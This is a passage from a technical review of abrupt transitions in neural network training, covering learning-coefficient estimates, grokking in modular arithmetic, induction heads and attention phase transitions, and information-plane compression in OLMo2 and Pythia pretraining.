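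The main danger is that the walk leaves the neighbourhood. Some of Chen and colleagues' walks fell into arrangements with a lower loss, which gave negative estimates of λ, even though λ can't be negative. At n = 1,000, the value they used in training, a λ of 7 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 0.048, more than twice the difference between the pentagon and the hexagon. The estimate may therefore not describe a single arrangement.

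Smaller steps reduce this problem but require longer walks. For the estimates in the table above, Chen and colleagues used n = 5,000, chose step sizes by hand over a hundredfold range, and discarded walks that spent more than 5% of their time below the starting loss. The three estimates with known exact values were still 6% to 17% too high. For estimates made during training, they had to use a single step size because they couldn't know which arrangement would come next.

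The estimate also depends on the neighbourhood size the researcher chooses. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a region's coefficient equals the smallest local coefficient inside it, so a larger region can give a lower value. The theory describes the loss around a minimum, and a network in the middle of a jump isn't at one, so estimates on the plateaus are easier to interpret than those between them.

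Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared the estimator with other known values. For two-layer linear networks, the estimates depended quadratically on the number of hidden units, as predicted, but the fitted coefficients were about 13% too low. For polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, the estimates were also below the theoretical value, which is about half the degree.

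The polynomial estimates may be low because some coefficients barely affect the loss. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, x²⁰ never exceeds one millionth, so its coefficient can vary almost freely during a short walk. There were also only 500 data points, too few to determine all the coefficients of the largest polynomials. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different coefficients giving the same function on a restricted range of inputs. This is less likely, because two different polynomials can't agree everywhere on an interval.

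### Complexity as description length

The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted as a code length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who first describes a model and then uses it to encode n examples. A more precise description of the model is longer but shortens the encoding of the data. Describing the weights precisely enough to keep the average excess loss near 1/n takes about λ ln n nats, because the weights that achieve this loss fill about n^(−λ) of the available volume.

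At n = 1,000, this is about 70 bits for the pentagon and 85 for the hexagon. The hexagon's additional 15 bits are justified only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that. The free energy is therefore a total description length, which brings it closer to rate-distortion theory, although the message describes weights and a whole dataset rather than one input.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code with this extra length exists when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The six-feature autoencoder can't do that, so their theorem doesn't directly cover the polygons. They also found that in Pythia, a family of language models, models with higher estimated λ generally tolerated less compression in practice.

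### Can free energy predict the timing?

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where reaction times depend exponentially on an energy. If it holds, the logarithm of the transition time should be linear in the change in free energy.

In 60 toy models of superposition, whether the line sloped up or down depended on how Lakkapragada identified the jumps. Smoothing the loss curve and selecting large drops gave an upward slope, while a cruder method without smoothing gave a downward one. The transition times also fell into three clusters, possibly because of the detection method. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

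The choice of energy is a more basic problem. In chemistry, the exponential law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Two jumps with the same change in free energy can therefore take very different times if one has a higher barrier. Lakkapragada says the next step is to measure the barrier, but Ersoy and Wiesner's escape times from weight-penalty traps show that even this may not be enough.

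## Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic (grokking)

In grokking, accuracy on unseen examples jumps after the training loss is already close to zero, whereas the six-feature autoencoder's training loss fell during its jump. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers that learned to fill in the missing entries of a table. Several later theories explain the delay as slow compression.

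### A thousandfold delay

Each table lists the result of an operation for every pair of symbols. In the best-known example, the operation is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around at 97. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no information about the numbers' order or size. Accuracy on the training entries reached nearly 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step one million.

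On a linear time axis, this rise could take up to nine-tenths of the run, so it is much clearer that generalisation is delayed than that it is abrupt.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using between 25% and 30% of the table. Each percentage point of data removed increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies that time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

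The information bottleneck (IB) can't explain this dependence, because the number of training examples doesn't appear in its objective.

### Addition with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted these quickly but reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest only after about 10,000 epochs. By then it was using the following algorithm:

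1. Represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle.
2. Combine the waves for a and b with the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for sines.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), added up over the frequencies. Every term equals 1 when c is correct.

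The network used five main frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually direct. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the network's outputs with the cosine formula also lowered the test loss.

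### Three stages

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to build two progress measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies, so it shows how well the wave algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and shows how well the network fits the training data without them. The measures divide training into three stages:

- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400: the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, while the restricted loss and test loss stay high.
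- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400: the restricted loss falls and the excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the waves. The training and test losses barely change.
- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000: weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the remaining memorised answers. The test loss drops sharply.

The internal representation therefore changed gradually for thousands of epochs before the jump in accuracy. A calculation shows how leftover memorisation can keep accuracy low even when the network has a working algorithm. Suppose the waves add g to the score of the right answer, and the memorised part adds random noise with standard deviation s to all 113 scores. Accuracy on unseen pairs is about 8% when g = s, 31% when g = 2s and 91% when g = 4s. If weight decay steadily shrinks s, accuracy stays near chance while s is much larger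 than g, then rises quickly.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same stages in networks learning other group operations, such as combining permutations. In its example, circuit formation lasted from epoch 2,200 to 87,000, about ten times as long as in the addition network.

Both progress measures change well before the test loss does, but they can explain the jump in generalisation only after it has happened. Computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the trained network, and the data alone don't determine which frequencies a new run will use. Nanda and colleagues write that they "lack a general notion of criticality" that would predict the jump's timing.

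### Compressing the weights

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. It is the size of the smallest file that can describe the network's weights without changing the training loss too much.

The analysis starts from Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A string of a million 1s has a low K because a short program can print it, but a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. K can't be computed in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. Compressing a network's raw weights gives a loose bound, because they contain random detail left over from initialisation and training. The compressed size of the raw weights barely changed as the networks grokked.

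DeMoss and colleagues therefore allow a simplified set of weights θ̂ in place of the original θ. The complexity at tolerance ε is

min K(θ̂), subject to |L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε,

where L is the training loss. This is an algorithmic version of the rate-distortion function. The rate is the description length of one particular network, rather than an average over random inputs, and the distortion is the change in loss. They estimate it as follows:

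1. Choose a share τ and a bin width Δ.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest singular values that together make up the share τ, if this saves space. For example, a 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but ten singular values and their directions take only about 6,400 numbers.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. If the loss has changed by less than ε, compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record its size.
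5. Try other values of τ and Δ, and keep the smallest file.

They applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Complexity rose as the networks memorised, then fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation (weight decay or another penalty on complexity) never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared at other values of ε.

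The rise is easy to explain. The main experiments used ε = 1 nat. An untrained network has roughly the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero, ln 113 or about 4.7 nats, so almost nothing needs describing at the start. For addition, listing the answers to the roughly 2,550 training pairs without using any pattern takes about 17,400 bits, far more than stating the rule for addition.

The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main networks were trained with a penalty on the spread of their singular values and with noise added to their weights. This training favours low-rank weights that tolerate rounding, and the measure exploits both properties. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay provide a fairer test. They also grokked, but a simpler version of the measure, which only rounds the weights, did not show the rise and fall for addition and subtraction. The pattern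 may therefore depend on a good enough compressor.

Although the method borrows from rate-distortion theory, it doesn't provide a critical point. DeMoss and colleagues plotted complexity against ε for the finished networks and fitted curves of the form a ln ε + b, which have no kinks or jumps. They also connect complexity to a bound on test error, roughly

test error ≤ training error + √(K/2n),

where n is the number of training examples. With 2,550 examples, the bound says something only if K is below about 5,100 bits, and none of their networks compressed that far. Complexity changes along with generalisation here, but the theory doesn't specify a value at which generalisation should begin.

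### Shrinking classes

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, measure compression in the representation Z instead of the weights. In neural collapse, activities for inputs of the same class converge on their class average, the class averages become evenly spaced, and the last layer's weights line up with those averages. Sakamoto and Sato argue that the convergence within each class explains both grokking and the late compression that some researchers see in the information plane.

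Their central quantity is the within-class variance V, the average squared distance of an activity from its class average. They divide all activities by the length of the largest, so that merely scaling up Z doesn't change V. With two classes, suppose the average activity of each lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary between them. The error rate is then at most

1 / (1 + m²/V).

For m = 0.5, this is 50% at V = 0.25 and 4% at V = 0.01. The same V limits how much Z reveals about the input beyond its label. After adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the rescaled activity, they prove that

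I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) ≤ V / (2σ²).

With σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 12.5 nats to 0.5. But the limit depends on the chosen noise level. With σ = 0.01, it is still 50 nats at V = 0.01, which is too loose to imply much compression.

The variance over all possible inputs is what matters, but training uses only the training examples. Sakamoto and Sato show that the gap between the variance over the training examples and the variance over all inputs shrinks as the number of examples per class grows. They also bound the time needed for fitting and for collapse. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting takes on the order of 1/η steps and collapse on the order of 1/(λη), ignoring logarithmic factors. If λ = 0.01, collapse takes about a hundred times as long as fitting.

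These bounds guarantee that fitting and collapse happen by certain times, but don't rule out an earlier collapse. So they allow a long delay without proving that there must be one. The proof also assumes squared error, a particular type of network and a particular initialisation.

The paper's main experiment used MNIST digits and a network whose initial weights were eight times the usual size. The network fitted the training set early, and its test accuracy had reached 88% by step 100,000. The within-class variance fell later, when test accuracy rose. Both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. The estimated surplus information also fell, sometimes slightly later. Some of these estimates were negative, which the true value cannot be, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

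Collapse is unlikely to cause grokking in every system. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden representation that could collapse. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model where both complexity and error guide the search for a solution. Han and colleagues (2025) also argue that generalisation requires a flat loss surface rather than neural collapse.

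### Do the time scales match?

*A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025) proposes that three changes late in training are the same process: grokking, compression in the information plane and double descent. In double descent, test error rises and then falls again. Researchers usually plot this error against model size, but the paper considers it over training time.

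The experiments used a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 96 and on permutations of five objects. Division modulo 96 isn't defined for every divisor, because 96 isn't prime, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles the undefined cases. In the division task, the network fitted the training data after about 5,000 steps, around the time I(X;Z) peaked and the test error began its second fall. Test accuracy reached its maximum near step 100,000, when I(X;Z) stopped changing.

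Two of these three signals come from the same test results, so only I(X;Z) provides separate evidence. That evidence is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe how I(X;Z) was estimated, and some estimators show compression where none occurs.

The permutation task also fits the proposal less well. I(X;Z) peaked near step 100,000, when test accuracy began to rise. Power and colleagues' networks fitted the training data for this task within 10,000 steps. If the new network did the same, compression began when the network started to generalise rather than when it finished fitting the training data.

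In de Mello Koch and Ghosh's account, I(X;Z) is a natural measure of progress towards generalisation. They didn't use it to forecast when a run would generalise, and on the permutation task its fall would have given no advance warning.

### Large weights and lazy training

The eightfold initial weights in the MNIST experiment come from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Liu and colleagues plotted training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss was typically L-shaped, staying low once the weights were large enough. The test loss was U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data at once but generalise only when its weights have shrunk into that range. They used this picture to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks.

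This gives a rough time scale. In the MNIST experiment, weight decay multiplied each weight by 1 − λη = 0.99999 at every step, which by itself would shrink the weights eightfold in about 208,000 steps. That is the right order of magnitude, but it isn't a forecast because the gradient also changes the weights.

Weight size can't be the whole explanation. DeMoss and colleagues argue that small weights are only one way for a network to be simple. Weight decay isn't always necessary, since networks generalised without it in Power and colleagues' million-step run and in the two-phase experiments. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, but their networks had less of the table to learn from and trained for only 40,000 epochs, so they might have generalised with more training.

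In another account, the network first fits the training data through lazy training, in which its weights move so little that its representation stays almost fixed. Large initial weights favour this. The network then changes its representation and generalises. Sakamoto and Sato describe work on this change by Lyu and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues as the closest to their own. Rubin and colleagues instead treat grokking as a first-order transition in a mean-field theory, which replaces many interacting units with their average effect.

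### A threshold calculated from the data

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate the minimum amount of data a network needs to grok. In their main example, phase retrieval, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the target is (θ*·x)², the square of a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ*. The network is a single unit that must learn the direction of θ*.

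Squaring hides the sign, so θ* and −θ* fit the data equally well, and the average gradient initially points towards neither. Training then proceeds in two stages:

1. Within any fixed number of steps, the unit's weights stay almost at right angles to θ* when d is large. The unit still overfits its training examples to some extent.
2. Training approaches a saddle. If the ratio of examples to inputs, n/d, is above a threshold, the loss curves downwards in a direction that leans towards θ*. The weights move in that direction, and the gap between training and test loss closes.

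To find the threshold, Montanari and Wang calculate the loss's curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of its Hessian. Most form a continuous band, but above the threshold a separate negative eigenvalue appears, and its eigenvector has a definite overlap with θ*. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors has such an overlap.

The calculation gave a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input for a GeLU unit (a smooth version of ReLU) and 3.6 for another activation function. When 60 networks were trained at each setting, with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, the success rate rose from near zero to near one around both predicted values. The best efficient method needs only 0.5 examples per input, so the threshold depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the task.

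The waiting time changes with the same ratio. With 5,000 inputs and a GeLU unit:

| Examples per input | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never finds θ* |
| 10 | Finds it after about 300 steps |
| 15 | Finds it after about 100 steps |
| 50 | Finds it quickly, with little overfitting |

The wait lengthens near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue approaches zero, so the weights leave the saddle more slowly. This resembles critical slowing down, with n/d in place of β. If the wait were inversely proportional to the distance above 6.0, going from 10 to 15 examples per input would cut it from 300 steps to 133; the observed wait was 100 steps. These results come from single runs, which are too few to establish a law.

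Montanari and Wang prove when the negative eigenvalue appears, but they rely on a heuristic argument and simulations for the claim that gradient descent then follows the corresponding direction to θ*. They calculate that the threshold rises from 4.35 at the start of training to 5.85 after ten steps, and extrapolate to estimate that it levels off at 6.0.

In the addition network, the useful representation formed gradually, and accuracy jumped after weight decay removed the memorised answers. But in phase retrieval, the useful direction appears late, and the training objective doesn't penalise complexity. The same delay between training and test performance can therefore have different causes, and not all of them require compression.

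The threshold of 6.0 doesn't apply to modular arithmetic, because the theory assumes Gaussian inputs and training of only the first layer of weights. Consistent with the theory, Power and colleagues found that removing data greatly delays generalisation. But they describe the increase in delay as exponential, which wouldn't require a threshold, and the range from 25% to 30% is too narrow to show whether one exists.

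### Predicting the step

Without a theory, the simplest way to forecast when a network will generalise is to extrapolate from other runs. If a network trained on 30% of the permutation table takes 50,000 steps to generalise, then by Power and colleagues' 40–50% rule, one trained on 25% would take between 270,000 and 380,000 steps. The upper figure is about 40% above the lower one, and this range doesn't include variation between random seeds. The forecast also requires at least one similar network that has already grokked.

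Forecasting grokking from the early part of a single run is harder. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) cites one attempt, *Predicting grokking long before it happens* (2023), which examines the loss landscape of models that grok. Montanari and Wang's theory suggests another approach, because a negative eigenvalue of size κ makes a small movement towards θ* grow by a factor of about 1 + ηκ per step. With 5,000 inputs, the initial overlap with θ* is typically about 0.014, so reaching 0.5 requires 35-fold growth. This takes about 73 steps at ηκ = 0.05 and about 360 at 0.01. The estimate assumes constant curvature during the escape and applies only when a saddle causes the delay.

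## Transformers, from single attention patterns to language-model pretraining

The first section described how language models suddenly get better at using earlier text. Researchers have traced this improvement to a change in attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between tokens. Attention is also involved in most of the other sudden changes they have found inside transformers.

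### Attention and induction heads

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. The usual conversion, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Each layer has several heads, and training determines how each one scores tokens.

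An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. Olsson and colleagues explain how two heads together predict "Okafor":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so "Okafor" now carries a record that it followed "Ms".
2. At the second "Ms", the induction head in a later layer searches for a token with that record, finds "Okafor" and raises its probability.

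The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so researchers can identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens. One-layer models don't develop them.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning (the use of earlier text to predict later text) rose as induction heads formed, and the training loss showed a bump at the same time. When they changed the architecture to alter when induction heads could form, the timing of the rise shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and it gives stronger support to the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning than to the claim that they account for most of it.

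The change is probably abrupt because the earlier head's record helps little until a later head uses it, and the later head has nothing to use until that record exists. The two weights in the two-weight example depend on each other in the same way. This explanation doesn't involve compression.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, cite a calculation of how long an induction head takes to form in a simplified model, a two-layer linear transformer. The head forms in two stages, one taking time proportional to the sequence length and the other taking time proportional to the square of that length. Lavie and colleagues point out that we can't tell a true phase transition from a fast but smooth change using such time scales.

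### Attention to grammar in BERT

In BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, attention to grammatically related words jumps before grammatical ability does. To test whether the first jump causes the second, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* added a term to the training loss that discouraged this attention pattern. Models trained this way didn't develop normal grammatical ability, so the pattern seems to be necessary for it.

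Discouraging the pattern for only a short time improved the final model, which suggests that the pattern competes with other useful things a network can learn. The intervention shows that grammatical ability depends on the pattern, but it doesn't predict the step at which either change will occur.

### What happens during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu studied the period before a jump in small transformers. In their main task, a one-layer network reads 16 numbers, each between 1 and 16. It must copy the first number and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input begins 3, 5, 16, the output should begin 3, 8, 4. Every training step uses new examples, so the network can't memorise a training set and the delay isn't grokking.

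The network soon learned to copy the first number but got most of the sums wrong. Within about 50 steps, it was also repeating about 80% of its outputs in the next position. Its internal states at different output positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (a value of 1 means that two states point in the same direction). The states were much less similar before training, so training caused this collapse.

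Attention improved throughout the plateau, before the loss suddenly dropped. The share of attention on the numbers needed for each output rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. It rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed.

To test whether attention was the cause, Gopalani and Hu changed it directly:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start | Faster learning; similarity peaks at about 0.6 |
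| Multiply it by 0.2 or 0.5 | Longer plateau, with more repetition |
| Start with attention and embeddings from a trained network | No significant plateau |
| Start with only the later processing layer or the embeddings from a trained network | Plateau remains |

(Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network.) Given these results, slow learning of attention is probably the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention is slow to learn on these tasks, so they can't calculate how long a plateau will last.

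The information bottleneck (IB) doesn't explain the order of learning here. The first output carries 4 bits and each sum carries about 4.1, so the network didn't learn the most informative output first. The input also determines every output exactly, which leaves only one critical point, at β = 1. A simpler explanation is that copying requires attention to only one number, while each sum requires attention to two.

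Gopalani and Hu found partial solutions in other tasks too. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, for example, the network learned the leading 0 or 1 of the answer before the other digits. Repetition itself was easy to learn, as the loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct answer was the first input number repeated 16 times.

They also describe work by Hoogland and colleagues, who use the local learning coefficient (the complexity measure from the polygon autoencoder) to divide transformer training into stages. In that work, a small language model first learned which tokens commonly follow one another, then longer common phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit. Researchers have to estimate the coefficient from existing checkpoints, so it can help them identify a stage but doesn't by itself forecast the next one.

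### Predicting how much data copying requires

Lavie and colleagues give the most precise predictions for attention. They study the first half of an induction circuit, the head that copies information from the previous token. Their one-layer network receives a sequence of random tokens, and at each position it must output the token before it.

They calculated the Bayesian posterior over attention patterns after P training sequences. P is the tradeoff parameter, as the number of examples was for the polygons. The calculation reduces the table of attention weights to two numbers: the strength of uniform attention, which treats all positions equally, and the strength of attention to the previous token.

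The predicted transitions depend on how the network converts scores into attention:

- With softmax, attention is nearly uniform at small P. At a critical P, the best solution jumps to copying, so the transition is discontinuous.
- With linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the network at first makes no use of the context. Uniform attention then appears in a continuous transition, and copying gradually replaces it as P increases further.

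A simplified calculation shows how softmax can produce a jump. In a sequence of 25 tokens, equal scores give each token 4% of the attention. Raising the correct token's score by s gives it a weight of

w = e^s / (e^s + 24).

The value of w is 10% at s = 1 and 69% at s = 4. Suppose the penalty for large weights is proportional to s² and the benefit of copying is proportional to Pw². As P rises, the best w jumps from about 4% to about 77%. Values in between are never optimal, because they incur much of the penalty for little benefit.

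In the full theory, the critical P for softmax grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length. Doubling the length from 25 to 50 tokens should therefore require about three times as many sequences. For linear attention, the onset of uniform attention grows roughly as V², where V is the number of different tokens, and the onset of copying grows roughly as L^1.5 V^0.5.

Lavie and colleagues tested these predictions on networks trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and on samples from the posterior. With softmax, the loss dropped sharply at about 300 training sequences. The predicted boundary shifted with the drop as they varied L and V.

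The match for linear attention is less exact. The theory predicts that uniform attention begins at 23 sequences and the shift towards copying at about 322. The paper reports the first transition in its experiments at about 100, but its examples show no contribution from attention at 20 sequences and uniform attention at 100, so the true onset may lie anywhere between them. The paper also reports only the linear-attention runs that reached the best solution, and the theory doesn't predict how often a run will do so.

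The formulas use only the sequence length, the number of different tokens, the noise level and the scales of the weights, all of which the researchers choose before training. They predict whether there will be a jump, which attention patterns will appear and in what order, and how much data each pattern needs. However, they assume a very wide network with strong regularisation, and they don't predict the training step at which a jump happens.

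The amount of data could provide a link to training time. If a language model reads each text only once, the number of examples it has seen, P, grows with every step, much as the compression penalty changes during training in an annealed autoencoder. A jump should then occur at the critical P or somewhat later. The copying experiments don't test this, because P is fixed for each network.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that a discontinuous transition has no warning signs, so measurements of the network alone would not predict the onset of copying. That conclusion applies to changes in P, and during training a network may still move gradually towards a solution that became optimal at a sharp threshold. Gopalani and Hu saw such gradual change in attention before the loss fell. Their main experiments used linear attention, but they report similar results with softmax.

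### The information plane at language-model scale

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured compression during the pretraining of OLMo2, a family of language models with public checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) first increased. At about the time the loss began to level off, I(X;Z) started to fall, and it kept falling slowly over most of the remaining training.

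To make these measurements affordable, they used a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale the activity for each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random reference directions and divide each token's activity among them, giving the closest directions the largest shares.
3. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy (the uncertainty about which reference direction applies).
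4. Repeat the calculation separately for each label, such as each current token, and subtract the average of the results from the overall entropy.

For example, suppose there are only two reference directions and two equally common words. One word has shares of 98% and 2%, and the other has the reverse. The overall shares are 50% each, so their entropy is 1 bit. The entropy for each word is 0.14 bits, so the estimated information is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 bits.

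With 100 reference directions, the estimate can't exceed 6.6 bits per layer. It measures how activity clusters by direction, so it shares the limitations of the binned estimates from smaller networks. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 reference directions and with different collections of text.

The complete text before a token is usually unique, so they took X to be the last one to four tokens and Y to be the same number of following tokens. With one token, I(X;Z) fell late in training while I(Y;Z) stayed roughly constant, but with three or four, both fell. They measure compression by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which can rise even as Z loses predictive information. For example, if I(Y;Z) falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and I(X;Z) from 0.25 to 0.20, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

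The ratio is also unreliable for rare sequences. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, the method would give the same value for I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z), so the ratio would be 1 whatever the network had learned. Conklin and colleagues rely mainly on shorter sequences and acknowledge that the four-token estimates are noisy. Even so, rare sequences may partly explain why the ratio gets closer to 1 as the context gets longer.

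### Model size and early collapse

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model also expanded and then compressed. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded, but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from a ratio of 1. Conklin and colleagues conclude that smaller models struggle to compress.

Results from Pythia, another family with public checkpoints, complicate this conclusion. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models trained on about 7.5% as much text as the smallest of the three OLMo2 models. The amount of data relative to model size may therefore matter more than size alone.

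Before the long expansion, language models can go through a much shorter collapse. Gopalani and Hu measured the similarity of final-layer states for different generated tokens. In several Pythia models, the similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600.

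Nearly parallel states are divided among the reference directions in nearly the same proportions, so the soft-entropy method would give a low estimate of the information in them. Part of the early expansion may therefore be a recovery from this collapse. The comparison is only suggestive, because Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers and used ordinary web text.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (Ge and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual features across checkpoints. Conklin and colleagues describe its account of when features emerge as consistent with expansion followed by compression. But features and total information needn't change together. A network can replace one feature with another while I(X;Z) stays the same, or make an existing feature more distinct without adding a new one.

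### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. The correlation between average score and I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) was 0.52. Models with lower I(X;Z) also tended to score better (correlation −0.38), while I(Y;Z) alone had almost no correlation with average score.

The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with preference information. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters had preferred, and estimated how much information Z carries about whether an answer was the preferred one. The preferred answers were often more relevant or correct, so a capable model would probably distinguish them anyway. The 47 models also come from only six families, so they amount to fewer than 47 independent data points.

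These correlations help predict how finished models perform, but not when a model will change during training. They also vary by task. On a test of following precise instructions, the correlation with the compression ratio was only 0.07, while the correlation with preference information was 0.39.

### A bound without critical points

Conklin and colleagues describe the models as approaching the IB bound, but the bound they use is the straight line

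I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z).

The slope of the true IB curve is 1/β, so a line with slope 1 corresponds to β = 1 everywhere. The line has no kinks that could mark transitions at larger β, so a network's distance from it wouldn't show whether the network had passed through several IB critical points or none.

The best achievable representation can also be far from the line. For the images of zeros and ones with 20% of their labels flipped, no representation can have a ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z) above 0.36, so even an optimal one would look poorly compressed by this measure. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true curve generally lies below the line, but they use the line because computing the curve for a large vocabulary is impractical.

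For short contexts, the line isn't a strict limit. The limit relies on Z depending on the text only through X, but when X is only the current token, Z can also contain information from earlier tokens. For example, the activity at "bank" after "river" can help predict the next word in a way that "bank" alone can't. I(Y;Z) could then exceed I(X;Z).

Language is nevertheless a more promising place to look for a series of IB transitions than image classification with clean labels. The preceding text rarely determines the next token, and some distinctions in that text predict the token more reliably than others, so critical points could occur at different values of β. Researchers could test this directly using an artificial language with a small vocabulary and known next-token probabilities. They could calculate its critical points, train a transformer on it, and check whether the network learns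 the distinctions in the calculated order.

Closely spaced checkpoints would be essential. If 150 checkpoints were spread evenly over 4 trillion training tokens, they would be about 27 billion tokens apart, but the rise in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues recorded took only about 2.5 billion tokens.

### Counting jumps in image classifiers

A simpler way to study reorganisations is to count them. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, did this for image classifiers with 18, 50 and 101 layers. The study took networks already trained on a large image collection and trained them further on other datasets in 75 runs. It counted a jump whenever class separability in any of four parts of the network changed by more than 5% of its starting value between measurements.

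Networks with more jumps had lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the networks also differed in depth. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer networks averaged 0.7 jumps and 85.5% accuracy, while the 101-layer networks averaged 8.7 jumps and 74.0%.

With each depth treated as a separate category, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.26, neither statistically significant. On CIFAR-100, the correlation remained significant under the assumption that accuracy changes linearly with depth, but that assumption is hard to check with only three depths.

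The counts may not represent sudden changes either. The study measured separability every five epochs over 50 epochs, so it could count at most about ten jumps. An average of 8.7 means separability changed by more than the threshold in almost every interval. A steady rise from 0.20 to 0.22 to 0.24 would count as two jumps, because each change is 10% of the starting value. Jithendrakumar didn't test other thresholds or keep the separability measurements needed to do so.

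### Can many small jumps look smooth?

Averaging can hide jumps, as the first section explained. As a rough example, suppose a language model learns 1,000 patterns at random times over 100,000 steps. Each takes 200 steps to learn and lowers the average loss by 0.002 nats. The model then learns about 50 patterns every 5,000 steps, so the loss falls by about 0.10 nats in each 5,000-step interval, typically varying by only 0.014 nats. The curve looks almost smooth. Induction heads are easier to detect because they help with many predictions at once.

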